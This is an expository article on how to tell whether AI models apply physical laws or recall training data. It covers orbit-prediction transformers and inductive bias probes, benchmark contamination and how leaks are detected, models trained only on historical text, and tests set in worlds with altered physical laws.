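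A test on an unfamiliar compound can look hard but require only interpolation. Sodium chloride, or table salt, is built from repeating cubes 5.64 ångströms wide. Suppose a model's training data contains no sodium compounds but includes the cube widths for lithium chloride (5.14 ångströms) and potassium chloride (6.29 ångströms). Sodium sits between lithium and potassium in the periodic table, so the model could simply average the two widths. The result, 5.72 ångströms, is off by just over 1 percent.

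Caesium is at the end of the series. The width increases by 0.29 ångströms from potassium chloride to rubidium chloride, and the same increase again would give 6.87 ångströms for caesium chloride. The true width is 4.12 ångströms, because the atoms in caesium chloride pack in a different arrangement at room temperature. Holding out caesium therefore tests the model in a new regime, which holding out sodium does not do, although each removes only one element.

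*Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, published in *Communications Materials* in 2025, found that many supposedly hard splits test interpolation. A model can therefore pass many leave-one-group-out tests without extrapolating. Evaluators can guard against this by checking whether the remaining materials surround each hidden group and reporting results for the surrounded groups separately.

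### What each design can rule out

The designs differ most in how they treat a model that copies. The table compares such a model with one that correctly applies the physics, and lists what could still explain a pass:

| Design | Model that copies known cases | Model that applies the physics | What could still explain a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structures released after the cutoff | Passes if most are familiar | Passes | A near-identical older structure |
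| Low-similarity group | Mostly fails | Passes | A likeness that the score misses |
| Pocket filled or inverted | Leaves the ligand in place | Moves the ligand out | A habit of avoiding crowded pockets |
| New ligands for a known protein | Often passes | Passes | Contacts shared with earlier ligands |
| Hidden group of materials | Passes if similar groups remain | Passes | Interpolation between those groups |

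Only the altered pocket makes the two models give different answers to the same question, so even a wrong answer is informative. A ligand that stays in a filled pocket suggests copying, whereas an ordinary miss in the low-similarity group could come from copying badly or calculating badly. As with textbook formulas, evaluators also need cases in which the usual answer is still right, to catch models that overreact to a change, as Chai-1 did to the first methyl group.

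Laboratories could combine the designs by making altered versions of a protein such as Mac1, measuring which ligands still bind and where, and withholding the results until the models have made their predictions. Models that copy known binding patterns would score poorly when an alteration changes binding, and models that overreact to alterations would score poorly when binding stays intact. The correct answers would come from measurements instead of simulations.

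## Whether a model that predicts orbits has learned gravity

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves along an ellipse, with the Sun at one of the ellipse's two focal points. He also found that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of half its ellipse's length. These rules predict where a planet will be but not why it moves that way. Later in the century, Isaac Newton explained the motion with a law of force:

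F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ is the mass of the planet, m₂ is the mass of the Sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton could derive Kepler's ellipses from this law and his laws of motion. These laws also cover cases that Kepler's rules don't. If the Sun were twice as heavy, for example, a planet at the Earth's distance would orbit it in 258 days. Kepler's rules can't give this figure because they don't include the Sun's mass.

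Accurate predictions of position don't show which kind of knowledge produced them. Freeborn imagines an inventor giving a mechanical neural network to Emperor Rudolf II, Kepler's patron. One version draws a smooth curve through the recorded positions of Mars in the sky. Another fits orbits to Earth and Mars and uses them to calculate where Mars will appear. Neither version includes a force, but both could match the records.

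### Training a transformer on simulated orbits

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits, as Kepler could, has also learned Newton's law of gravity. The researchers trained a transformer, the design behind most language models, with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems of up to ten planets each. They recorded the positions of the planets and their star every week or every six months, for a total of 20 billion tokens, the units a transformer reads and predicts. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins about two million kilometres wide. The transformer learned to predict the next position.

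On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the true values. A high R² is easy to reach here because planets often move only a short way between observations. According to the researchers' error figures, repeating a planet's last position would account for more than 99.8 percent of the variation around its average position. Still, the transformer's average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that method's.

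The simulation ignored the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. Kepler's laws were therefore enough to predict every position, and training did not reward the transformer for learning about forces.

### The inductive bias probe

When the data fit several rules, a learner's inductive bias determines which one it adopts. Vafa and colleagues start from the no-free-lunch theorem, which states, roughly, that no learner beats another on average if every possible rule is equally likely. A learner can do better only on the rules it favours. If a model has learned a law, it should therefore favour rules that depend on the quantities in that law, which the researchers call the state. For an orbit, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Their test, the inductive bias probe, works as follows:

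1. Choose a law and identify the state it depends on.
2. Create a small dataset in which the output depends only on the state.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model, which means training it further, on this dataset.
4. Record the copy's predictions for inputs that were not in the dataset.
5. Repeat this with many datasets and check whether the predictions follow the state. Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples each.

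MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* illustrates the simplest case with a frog on a row of lily pads. The frog calls out "right", "left" or "stay" with each move. The input is the list of calls, and the state is the pad the frog ends up on. Each dataset labels every pad 0 or 1 at random. Two measures summarise the predictions:

R-IB = P(same prediction | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

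R-IB measures the model's inductive bias towards respecting the state, and D-IB its bias towards distinguishing states. Suppose the frog starts on pad 1, and one dataset labels pad 2 as 0 and pad 3 as 1. Three imaginary models then make these predictions for four inputs:

| Input | Final pad | Model that tracks the pad | Model that always answers 0 | Model that answers 1 if the last call is "right" |
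|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B: right, right, left | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: right, right | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D: right, right, stay | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **R-IB** | | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **D-IB** | | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Two pairs of inputs end on the same pad (A with B, and C with D), and the other four pairs end on different pads. The model that always answers 0 has a perfect R-IB even though it gives the same answer for every pad, so an evaluator needs both measures. Random labels often give two pads the same value, which lowers even a perfect model's D-IB, so the researchers rescale both scores to make 1 perfect and 0 uninformative.

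With five pads, a transformer trained on lists of calls always chose a legal next move but scored only 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB. In Othello, where the state is the position on the board, 99.9 percent of the preferred moves of a transformer trained on games were legal. It scored 0.70 for R-IB and 0.62 for D-IB, while a transformer with no training on games scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained model was especially likely to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves, which suggests that it tracked what it needed to choose a move rather than the whole board.

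Despite these low scores, the model had learned something useful about the board from its training on games. After fine-tuning to judge which colour had more tiles, which depends only on the board, it was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the transformer without that earlier training.

### Five samples and five formulas for gravity

Vafa and colleagues compared the transformer on orbits with an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

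They also tested it on force directly. After fine-tuning on the true forces at 1 percent of the points in our own solar system's orbits, it predicted the remaining forces poorly. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. To find out what law the predictions implied, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of 1,000 predictions and got five different results:

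| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three leave out distance. The second is nearly constant, because the simulated planets have at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass.

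Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But the samples were drawn at random from one set of test predictions, so a simpler explanation is that the predictions follow no compact formula and the search program fitted a different formula to the chance features of each sample. Under either explanation, the transformer was not applying Newton's law. The same search found the correct law in all five samples of the oracle's predictions.

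The comparison with the oracle is somewhat unfair, because the oracle received the masses and the transformer received only positions. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so the positions barely reveal it, and the strength of the force depends on it. The researchers reduced this problem by including the true force at two points from each test system in the fine-tuning data, which would let a model work out the scale. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose orbits do reveal both masses. Its predictions gave

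F ∝ m₁/exp(r)

This force does weaken with distance, but far too quickly. If the distance doubles from 10 to 20 units, Newton's force falls to 1/4 of its original strength, while this one falls to about 1/22,000.

### Three language models and an unnamed force

Language models are trained on text about gravity, so Vafa and colleagues also ran a small experiment with OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They couldn't fine-tune these proprietary models, so they put the examples in the prompt. For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the strength at the rest. The prompt mentioned a planet orbiting a sun but called the force an "outcome".

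A model could solve this by guessing that the outcome follows an inverse-square law and checking the guess against the known values. In the researchers' sample prompt, the outcome is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01). The planet's squared distance from the sun there is 728.3, and multiplying that by the outcome gives 0.0212. The next known value gives the same product. At the last position, the squared distance is 656.5, so the outcome should be 0.0212/656.5, or about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

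Most of the models' predictions were poor. The July version of *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that symbolic regression produced F ∝ m₁ for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and F ∝ 1/(m₂ − 0.50) for Claude Sonnet 4. Neither formula includes distance, so both describe a force that stays constant throughout an orbit. In the sample prompt, a constant force would be about 10 percent too low by the last position.

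This is weak evidence about how language models reason. With five solar systems, each mass takes only five values, so many formulas could fit. The prompt also asked for all 450 numbers in one answer, and a model that knows the law might still take shortcuts in such a long calculation. All three models date from 2025, so their results don't show what current models can do.

### A reply that found Kepler's ellipses

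*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why the orbit transformer had failed, looking first at how the transformer represents positions. Each of the 7,000 bins starts as a random list of 768 numbers, so the transformer has to learn from data which bins are neighbours.

Liu and colleagues tested how well the transformer released by Vafa and colleagues had learned the planets' positions. They used a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers, fitted to reproduce a known quantity. The probe recovered the planets' coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud of points. Liu and colleagues argue that a model with such a poor map of space can't work out distances, and so can't work out gravity. The argument isn't conclusive, because they acknowledge that the map could be stored in a form a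 weighted sum can't read, and the transformer did predict positions very accurately.

In smaller experiments with sine waves, the error in the map depended on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Keeping the map equally good with twice as many bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data. In larger experiments, adding data helped less and less.

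Liu and colleagues then gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. Small errors built up as it fed its own predictions back in, and planets often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training fixed this, because the transformer learned to correct for errors. With a suitable amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than the best version with bins, whatever the amount of data. This may explain why Vafa and colleagues, who had also tried ordinary numbers, found that bins worked better.

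Even this transformer did not represent forces precisely when it could see 100 past positions. Newton's laws need only two, because the next position is approximately

r_next ≈ 2r_now − r_before − (GM r_now/|r_now|³)Δt²

where each r is a position measured from the sun, M is the sun's mass and Δt is the time between observations. In words, the planet repeats its last movement, and gravity shifts it slightly towards the sun. Take a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1, with GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2. It is now at (1, 0) and was previously at (0.9801, −0.1987). Repeating the last movement would take it to (1.0199, 0.1987). Gravity shifts it by 0.04 to (0.9799, 0.1987), very close to its true next position of (0.9801, 0.1987).

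Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers that could see only the last two positions. They used linear probes to look for the gravitational force, and for the size and orientation of the ellipse:

| Positions the transformer could see | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The transformer represented Newton's force almost perfectly when it had a short memory and Kepler's ellipse almost perfectly when it had a long one. Its predictions were more accurate with the long memory. Liu and colleagues attribute the greater accuracy to noise, which affects an ellipse fitted to many points less than a force calculated from two. On this task, choosing the model with the most accurate predictions would therefore mean choosing one that represents the ellipse rather than the force.

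In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the work, Liu argues that several models of the world can explain the same data equally well. Liu suggests training on more varied tasks, because Newton's laws also apply to chaotic systems, where fitting an ellipse fails.

### What the exchange settles

Both studies show that accurate predictions on the training task don't establish that a model has learned the governing law. Liu and colleagues' long-memory transformer is the clearer example because they could identify what it had learned instead.

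Liu and colleagues got a different result from Vafa and colleagues by changing the input format and the length of the memory, so the exchange does not show that neural networks can't learn the law of gravity. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, call Vafa and colleagues' orbit study the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation. They write that its models consistently failed to internalise Newtonian mechanics, but this describes only the models in that study.

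Other network designs have recovered force laws. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data. *Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) describes networks that learn a single energy-like function and derive the motion from it. The researchers trained them on simulated trajectories of three particles whose interaction can't be split into separate pairs. Symbolic regression then found the correct form of the interaction and estimated one coefficient, whose true value is 3, at 3.01 and 3.02 in two runs.

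In each of these cases, the researchers did part of the discovery themselves by building in some of the physics, as an evaluator does by supplying the Reynolds number. Lemos and colleagues' network had to obey Newton's laws of motion, and the Lagrangian networks received accelerations. Liu and colleagues supplied much less, but they limited their model's memory to two positions because they knew that Newton's laws need only two.

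Their task was also simpler than the original. Each simulation had one planet and the same value of GM, so the force depended only on the planet's current position. The short-memory transformer may have learned how gravity changes with distance, but the test can't show whether it learned how gravity depends on mass. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the fine-tuning test, so nobody knows whether their transformer would pass it.

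A linear probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, show this with a simulated cart that balances a pole. They added errors to the rule that predicts the next state and left the representation of the current state intact. The predictions got worse, but the probes still read the current state perfectly. With a fixed GM, two positions also determine the whole ellipse, so it isn't surprising that the probes found traces of both descriptions in both transformers. A more direct test would be to alter the force represented inside the network and see whether the predicted orbit bends accordingly. Studies of models' internal mechanisms use this kind of intervention.

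### A law the model holds but does not use

Fine-tuning changes a model, so a transformer might have learned Newton's law and then failed to apply it after fine-tuning. There is some evidence that further training can do this. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training language models on narrow topics gave them a constant internal bias towards those topics. In two of the three models, removing the bias improved performance on ordinary text, which the researchers take as a sign of overfitting. The force experiment fine-tuned the transformer for 10,000 steps, which may have been enough to disrupt what it had learned.

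Vafa and colleagues varied the amount of fine-tuning, but only for Othello. From 10 to 500 steps, the transformer's R-IB stayed between 0.70 and 0.78 and its D-IB between 0.59 and 0.63. If fine-tuning had erased a good representation of the board, both scores should have been clearly higher after ten steps.

Further training can also help a model use knowledge it already has. Gupta and Leslie (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, trained transformers on Rubik's Cubes and measured how accurately probes could read the state of the cube. Models with more accurate readings gained more from later practice at solving cubes. This suggests that a model with a good representation of gravity should have had an advantage in learning to predict forces, although the state of a cube is not a law, as gravity is.

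A better representation doesn't always improve predictions. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained transformers of about 109 million parameters on orbits, and trained some of them to report physical quantities as well. Learning to report angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, improved the forecasts. But more accurate reports did not automatically make long forecasts more reliable.

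The objection changes little for an evaluator who wants to know whether a model reasons from laws, because a law that the model doesn't use can't help it answer correctly when conditions change. The objection matters more to someone who wants to know what the same model could do after different training, because it may be easier to train a model to use a law it already holds than to teach it one it has never learned.

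## How test questions leak into training, and how leaks are found

Unlike the researchers who trained transformers on orbits, evaluators of language models rarely know exactly what data the models were trained on, and a test question can appear in that data in many forms. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 283 benchmarks and listed scores inflated by contamination as one of three major problems.

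### What counts as a leak

Suppose a test includes the problem of the block that falls onto a spring, with numbers that make the answer 27.6 centimetres. A model could have met the question in several forms:

| Leak | Example | What a correct answer may show |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The same text, followed by "27.6 centimetres" | The model remembers the answer |
| Paraphrase or translation | A sack of rice instead of a block, or the question in Portuguese | The model recognises the question in other words |
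| Solved problem with the same structure | A bungee jumper who stretches a cord | The model can adapt a known solution |
| Page found during the test | A homework website | The model can search and copy |

A question is worthless as a test of reasoning if the training data contains an exact copy with the answer, or if the model finds a web page that gives the answer during the test. A paraphrase with the same numbers is almost as damaging.

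Training on the bungee problem does less harm. The jumper falls the length of the slack cord and then stretches it, so energy conservation gives the same equation as for the block. A model that learned from this problem still has to recognize that the spring corresponds to the cord and put in new numbers. Its score fairly measures interpolation, which may be all an engineer needs. The score misleads only someone who takes it as evidence that the model can solve problems unlike any it has seen.

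*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "semantic duplicate" for a training example that looks different from a test question but teaches a model enough to solve it. The term covers both the sack of rice and the bungee jumper. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that solution fragments, online discussions and synthetic data can also lead a model to the answer, even after developers have deleted the question itself.

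### How much paraphrased questions raise scores

Spiesberger and colleagues searched for semantic duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data. They searched 1 percent of the general text and all the data from the later stages of training. They found duplicates for at least 76 percent of the problems in CodeForces and every problem in MBPP, both programming benchmarks. The MBPP result is not very surprising, because its problems are short Python exercises, such as flattening a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain many solutions to them. The researchers also found exact copies of about half of the logic puzzles in the ZebraLogic benchmark, an error that Olmo's developers have since fixed.

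To measure the effect on scores, the researchers used MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories. They rewrote half of its 250 problems and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the rewritten versions. Accuracy rose from 66 percent to about 86 percent on that half, and by the same amount on the half they had not rewritten. Training on text that only resembled the problems made little difference.

They then tried a more realistic dose of four duplicates of each problem per 10,000 training examples. Three small models (Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, with seven to nine billion parameters) scored 10 to 11 points higher on the untouched half than the same models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of this gap came from the clean version getting worse during training. The dose may also be too high for science questions, because the researchers estimated it from MBPP, whose exercises are unusually common.

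Duplicates also don't always help. Training on rewritten ZebraLogic puzzles barely changed Olmo 3's score on that benchmark, and one kind of rewriting lowered it by more than eight points. Training on duplicates of MBPP also raised the score on a different programming test from 55 to 67 percent, which suggests the model was learning to program more than it was learning one benchmark.

### Answers found by web search

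A model that can search the web may find a test's answers even if they were never in its training data. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues studied this with six medical benchmarks. They separated three kinds of leak: search results that point to a benchmark or exam site, pages that contain the question's text or its source, and pages that contain both the question and the answer. Only pages with both the question and the answer consistently helped the models.

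Most of their tests used Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, it came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. It got 95 percent of these right, compared with 85 percent of the rest. Leaving out the leaked questions would lower its score only from about 87 to 85 percent, because the agent could probably have answered most of them anyway. The commercial Gemini Deep Research is a clearer example. It visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical exam, but scored 99 percent with search and 97 percent without. Counting leaks can therefore overstate how much they inflate a score.

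Wang and colleagues report score inflation of up to 4 percent on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general benchmark. This figure is probably too high, because the agent found the answers to only three of those questions, which could have added at most two percentage points to its score.

One recommended safeguard is to give every agent the same closed collection of documents and inspect its searches. The choice of documents affects how often answers leak. An agent called Valyu, which appears to search curated sources, found no leaked answers to the 100 exam questions, but its leakage rate was 78 percent on a benchmark built from articles in the medical database PubMed.

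### Searching the training data and the model's memory

Developers usually look for leaks by searching the training data for text that also appears in test questions. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3, for example, looked for shared runs of 13 words. Such filters catch exact copies but miss questions that have been reworded. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published filters to the semantic duplicates they had found, and none removed more than 6.5 percent of them.

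Their own search compared meanings by converting each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content got similar lists. A language model then checked whether the closest matches were duplicates. This method finds far more duplicates, although the model missed some that people had identified. It also requires access to the training data, which outside evaluators seldom have.

Without that access, evaluators can test how readily the model completes a question. They can give it the first half and see whether it reproduces the second half word for word, or they can measure how much the text surprises it:

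surprise = −log₂(P)/B

Here P is the probability the model assigns to the text and B is the text's length in bytes. If the published wording of a question scores 0.4 and a careful paraphrase scores 0.9, the model has probably seen the published wording. But it may have seen the question without the answer. Also, a model that has learned from a question can't always recite it. These tests depend on exact wording, so Spiesberger and colleagues consider them unlikely to reveal semantic duplicates.

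### New, private and regenerated questions

Evaluators can avoid searching for leaks by using questions written after the model's training cutoff. The training data then can't contain exact copies, but a new question may still closely resemble an old one, just as most newly released protein structures resemble earlier ones. The cutoff also has to cover every stage of training, and the model must not be able to search the web.

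A private test set keeps the questions off the web, but testing a commercial model usually means sending them to its developer's computers, so the evaluator has to trust the developer not to keep them. Spiesberger and colleagues also found that training models on rewritten problems from a benchmark improved their performance on other problems from it that they had never seen. Training on paraphrases of a benchmark's public half can therefore raise a model's score on the private half too.

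Another method is to regenerate each question with new numbers, so that a memorised answer is wrong. *ABench-Physics* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) did this with 100 physics problems. The researchers made three variants of each, and a model got credit only if it solved every variant to within 1 percent. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.5 percentage points across 15 models from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's o3 dropped the most, from 79 to 51 percent. The researchers conclude that models often rely on superficial pattern matching.

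Their scoring rule could produce such a drop without any memorisation. A model that uses the right method every time but slips on 21 percent of its attempts, whatever numbers the problem uses, would solve 79 percent of single problems but get all three variants right only 49 percent of the time (0.79³). That is slightly worse than o3 did. The same calculation also predicts a larger drop than the real one for each of the other 14 models. The results therefore aren't good evidence of memorisation, though they don't rule it out. Comparing accuracy on the original problems with average accuracy on single variants would be more informative.

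A model can also apply a remembered formula to new numbers, so some evaluators change the wording as well. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) reports results for four models on 169 textbook problems rewritten to leave out standard constants and formulas. The largest model lost 1.8 points and the smallest lost 18.5. These drops differ in meaning from those caused by new numbers because the rewritten problems require more recall than the originals. The smaller models may have failed because they didn't remember the formulas.

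### Comparing old and new questions

Suppose a model scores 90 percent on questions published before its training cutoff and 75 percent on questions published afterwards. The fifteen-point drop might suggest that many of the old questions leaked. But people score 70 percent on the old questions and 60 percent on the new ones, so the new questions are probably harder. If the extra difficulty costs the model as many points as it costs people, it accounts for ten of the fifteen:

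(90 − 75) − (70 − 60) = 5

Leakage could explain the remaining five points, under these assumptions:

1. The people hadn't seen the old questions. If some had practised on them, part of their own drop is due to leakage, and the estimate for the model is too low.
2. The new questions haven't leaked to the model. Close paraphrases in its training data would raise its score on them and hide some of the leakage.
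3. The new questions don't depend on recent facts that people could have read about but the model could not.
4. Extra difficulty costs the model and people the same number of points.

There is little reason to expect the last assumption to hold for a model that starts from a much higher score. An alternative is to assume that difficulty multiplies everyone's odds of a correct answer by the same factor. People's odds fall from 70:30 (2.33) to 60:40 (1.5), a factor of 0.64. The model's odds on the old questions are 90:10, or 9. Multiplying by 0.64 gives 5.8, or a score of 85 percent. The model scored 75 percent, so difficulty leaves ten points unexplained instead of five.

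The five points could also easily be luck. With 200 questions in each set, the 95 percent margin of error on the model's drop is about seven points, even if we treat the people's scores as exact. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 2,700 questions in each set.

### Restating known discoveries

Evaluators can also disguise a known discovery and test whether a model rediscovers it. *AInstein*, a workshop abstract by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, proposed turning landmark discoveries into puzzles without their technical terms. Their full paper (2025), also titled *AInstein*, instead used 1,214 machine-learning papers from ICLR 2025, a leading conference. One language model rewrote each paper's abstract as a problem statement that left out the solution, and another proposed a solution and revised it in response to criticism.

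OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the best of the three models tested, proposed solutions that a language model judged successful for more than 70 percent of the problems. The proposed solutions matched the published method at most 19 percent of the time. Mishra and colleagues see this as evidence of problem-solving rather than recall.

The low match rate makes it unlikely that the model was mostly reciting those papers, but it could still have been recalling methods from others. For one problem about making a network's confidence more reliable, the published solution borrowed ideas from neuroscience, while the models proposed well-established statistical methods. The success rate is also uncertain, because nobody ran the proposed solutions, and using a different model as judge raised it from 74 to 84 percent.

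The matches are also hard to interpret. Some of the papers may have been public before the models' training cutoffs, and a problem statement can hint at the solution without mentioning it. One problem was to design a memory system for hierarchical data, and two models proposed hyperbolic space, as the published paper had. Researchers often use hyperbolic space for hierarchies, so the word "hierarchical" may have been enough to prompt that answer.

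In a separate study, 20 researchers compared models' proposals with published solutions to problems from ICLR 2026, which were too recent for the models to have memorised. Excluding ties, the researchers judged the model's proposal better at solving the problem in 73.5 percent of comparisons. This is better evidence that the models weren't recalling the published papers, although the researchers agreed only modestly with one another and judged the ideas from written descriptions.

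Names in a test question can also hint at the answer. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave an open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters pairs of rival explanations and asked which one reinterpreted existing findings. One pair was Einstein's account of moving bodies and Hendrik Lorentz's, which relied on an invisible medium called the aether. The model was right 87 percent of the time with the real names and 48 percent of the time without them, while guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

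The paper concludes that the model behaved as if it were recalling the history. But removing names also lowered the model's score, from 83 to 25 percent, on two cases the researchers made up, which it is unlikely to have read about. Removing names may therefore have removed information the model needed to understand the question. The model still got the Einstein case right every time without names, perhaps because it recognised the case from its structure.

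### Models trained only on old text

A more thorough way to prevent recall is to train a model only on text written before a discovery. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to act as if it lived in an earlier year, such as 1911, doesn't reliably remove later knowledge.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a version of this test in February 2026, according to the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) transcript *Fireside Chat* (2026). Developers would train an AI on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. Hassabis regards this as a test of full human-level AI and said the systems of the time clearly couldn't pass it.

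Several groups have built smaller historical models. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They gave it examples of programs in Python, a language created decades later, and asked it to write new ones. It solved a small share of the problems when given 100 attempts at each. All its correct programs were single lines or slight changes to the examples. In one, it changed a plus sign to a minus sign to turn a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it. The success is small, but the model can't have memorised Python code from text written before 1931.

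Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and asked it about findings that later led to quantum theory and relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* (张, 2026), reports that the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the modern idea of light quanta. It failed in most cases, and often only imitated the style of old physics texts.

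Keeping later knowledge out of these models is difficult. Archives give some documents the wrong date, and old books can have modern introductions or footnotes. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, despite a filter designed to remove later text. The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* states that the standard version of GPT-1900, another historical model, contains some data from after 1900.

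Modern AI used to prepare a historical model can also introduce later ideas. Levine and colleagues found that modern text-recognition programs inserted present-day facts into scanned pages, so they used older software. But they also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade talkie's answers during training, and trained the model on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that such feedback inevitably shapes talkie's behaviour.

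Researchers can check for leaks by asking a model about events after its training data cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) does this with questions based on 2,344 historical events. Correct answers about later events suggest a leak, but wrong answers don't prove that the data are clean, since a model may answer incorrectly even when the event is in its training data. A test about wars and presidents could also miss leaked physics text.

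A prompt can reveal part of a discovery even if the training data are clean. Machina Mirabilis received in its prompt Einstein's thought experiment about a lift, in which a person in a closed, accelerating box can't distinguish the acceleration from gravity. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that the hardest part of general relativity was finding the starting assumptions, and that a modern language model could plausibly work out the consequences if given them. On that view, the prompt supplied much of the hardest part. Einstein published the underlying idea in 1907, so a model could fairly have read it if its training text ran to 1911, but not if the text stopped at 1900.

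A failure by one of these models is weak evidence of what larger models could do. Talkie has far less text to learn from than a leading modern model, and much of that text contains scanning errors. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on uncorrected scans learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on text that people had transcribed. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 percent. A useful control would be to ask a historical model to derive results that physicists knew before its cutoff. If it can't, its failure to discover relativity may only show that it is weak at physics in general.

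## Tests with altered or invented laws of nature

Removing a discovery from a language model's training data takes a lot of work. An easier option is an altered-law test, which sets a question in an imaginary world whose laws make the discovery false and the textbook answers wrong. Like the altered binding pockets, this test separates a model that applies the physics from one that recalls familiar cases.

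Some evaluators state the new law and ask what follows from it. Others hide the law and have the model discover it from observations or experiments. Discovery is closer to research, but a failure is harder to interpret because the model may have collected the wrong data, missed the pattern in them or miscalculated.

### Applying a stated law

*Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a question about a universe where gravity weakens with the cube of the distance instead of the square. The paper treats a strong answer as a sign of deductive reasoning and an answer that reverts to real physics as a sign of memorisation.

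Suppose the question is how the length of a planet's year depends on its distance r from the star. A planet of mass m moving in a circle at speed v needs an inward force of mv²/r. If gravity supplies Km/r³, where K is a constant, then

mv²/r = Km/r³, so v = √K/r

and the year lasts

T = 2πr/v = 2πr²/√K

A planet twice as far from its star therefore has a year four times as long. Kepler's rule gives 2.8 times, so a model that answers 2.8 has used the wrong law.

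A correct answer is only moderate evidence of reasoning. As with the altered spring, a model could substitute the new force into a derivation it remembers. The case also isn't new, since Newton worked out orbits under an inverse-cube force in the *Principia*.

### Three worlds described in everyday language

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, kept the laws out of the prompt. The models read 10 to 12 plain descriptions of what a careful observer would see and had to work out the rules themselves. Each trial had four stages:

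1. The model writes rules that explain the observations.
2. It restates the rules precisely enough for someone else to use.
3. It uses the restated rules to predict what happens in new situations.
4. It checks its own work for errors.

Each stage ran in a fresh session, so the model had only the text it had written earlier. Zhang set up three worlds. In the first, force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration (F = mv), so a block reaches full speed the instant someone pulls it and stops the instant they let go. The second follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavy things fall faster and smoke rises because it belongs higher up. In the third, called Decay World, every quantity an observer can measure directly loses 1 percent of its value each second, including the swing of a spring, the warmth of a cup, the spin of a top and the size of an orbit.

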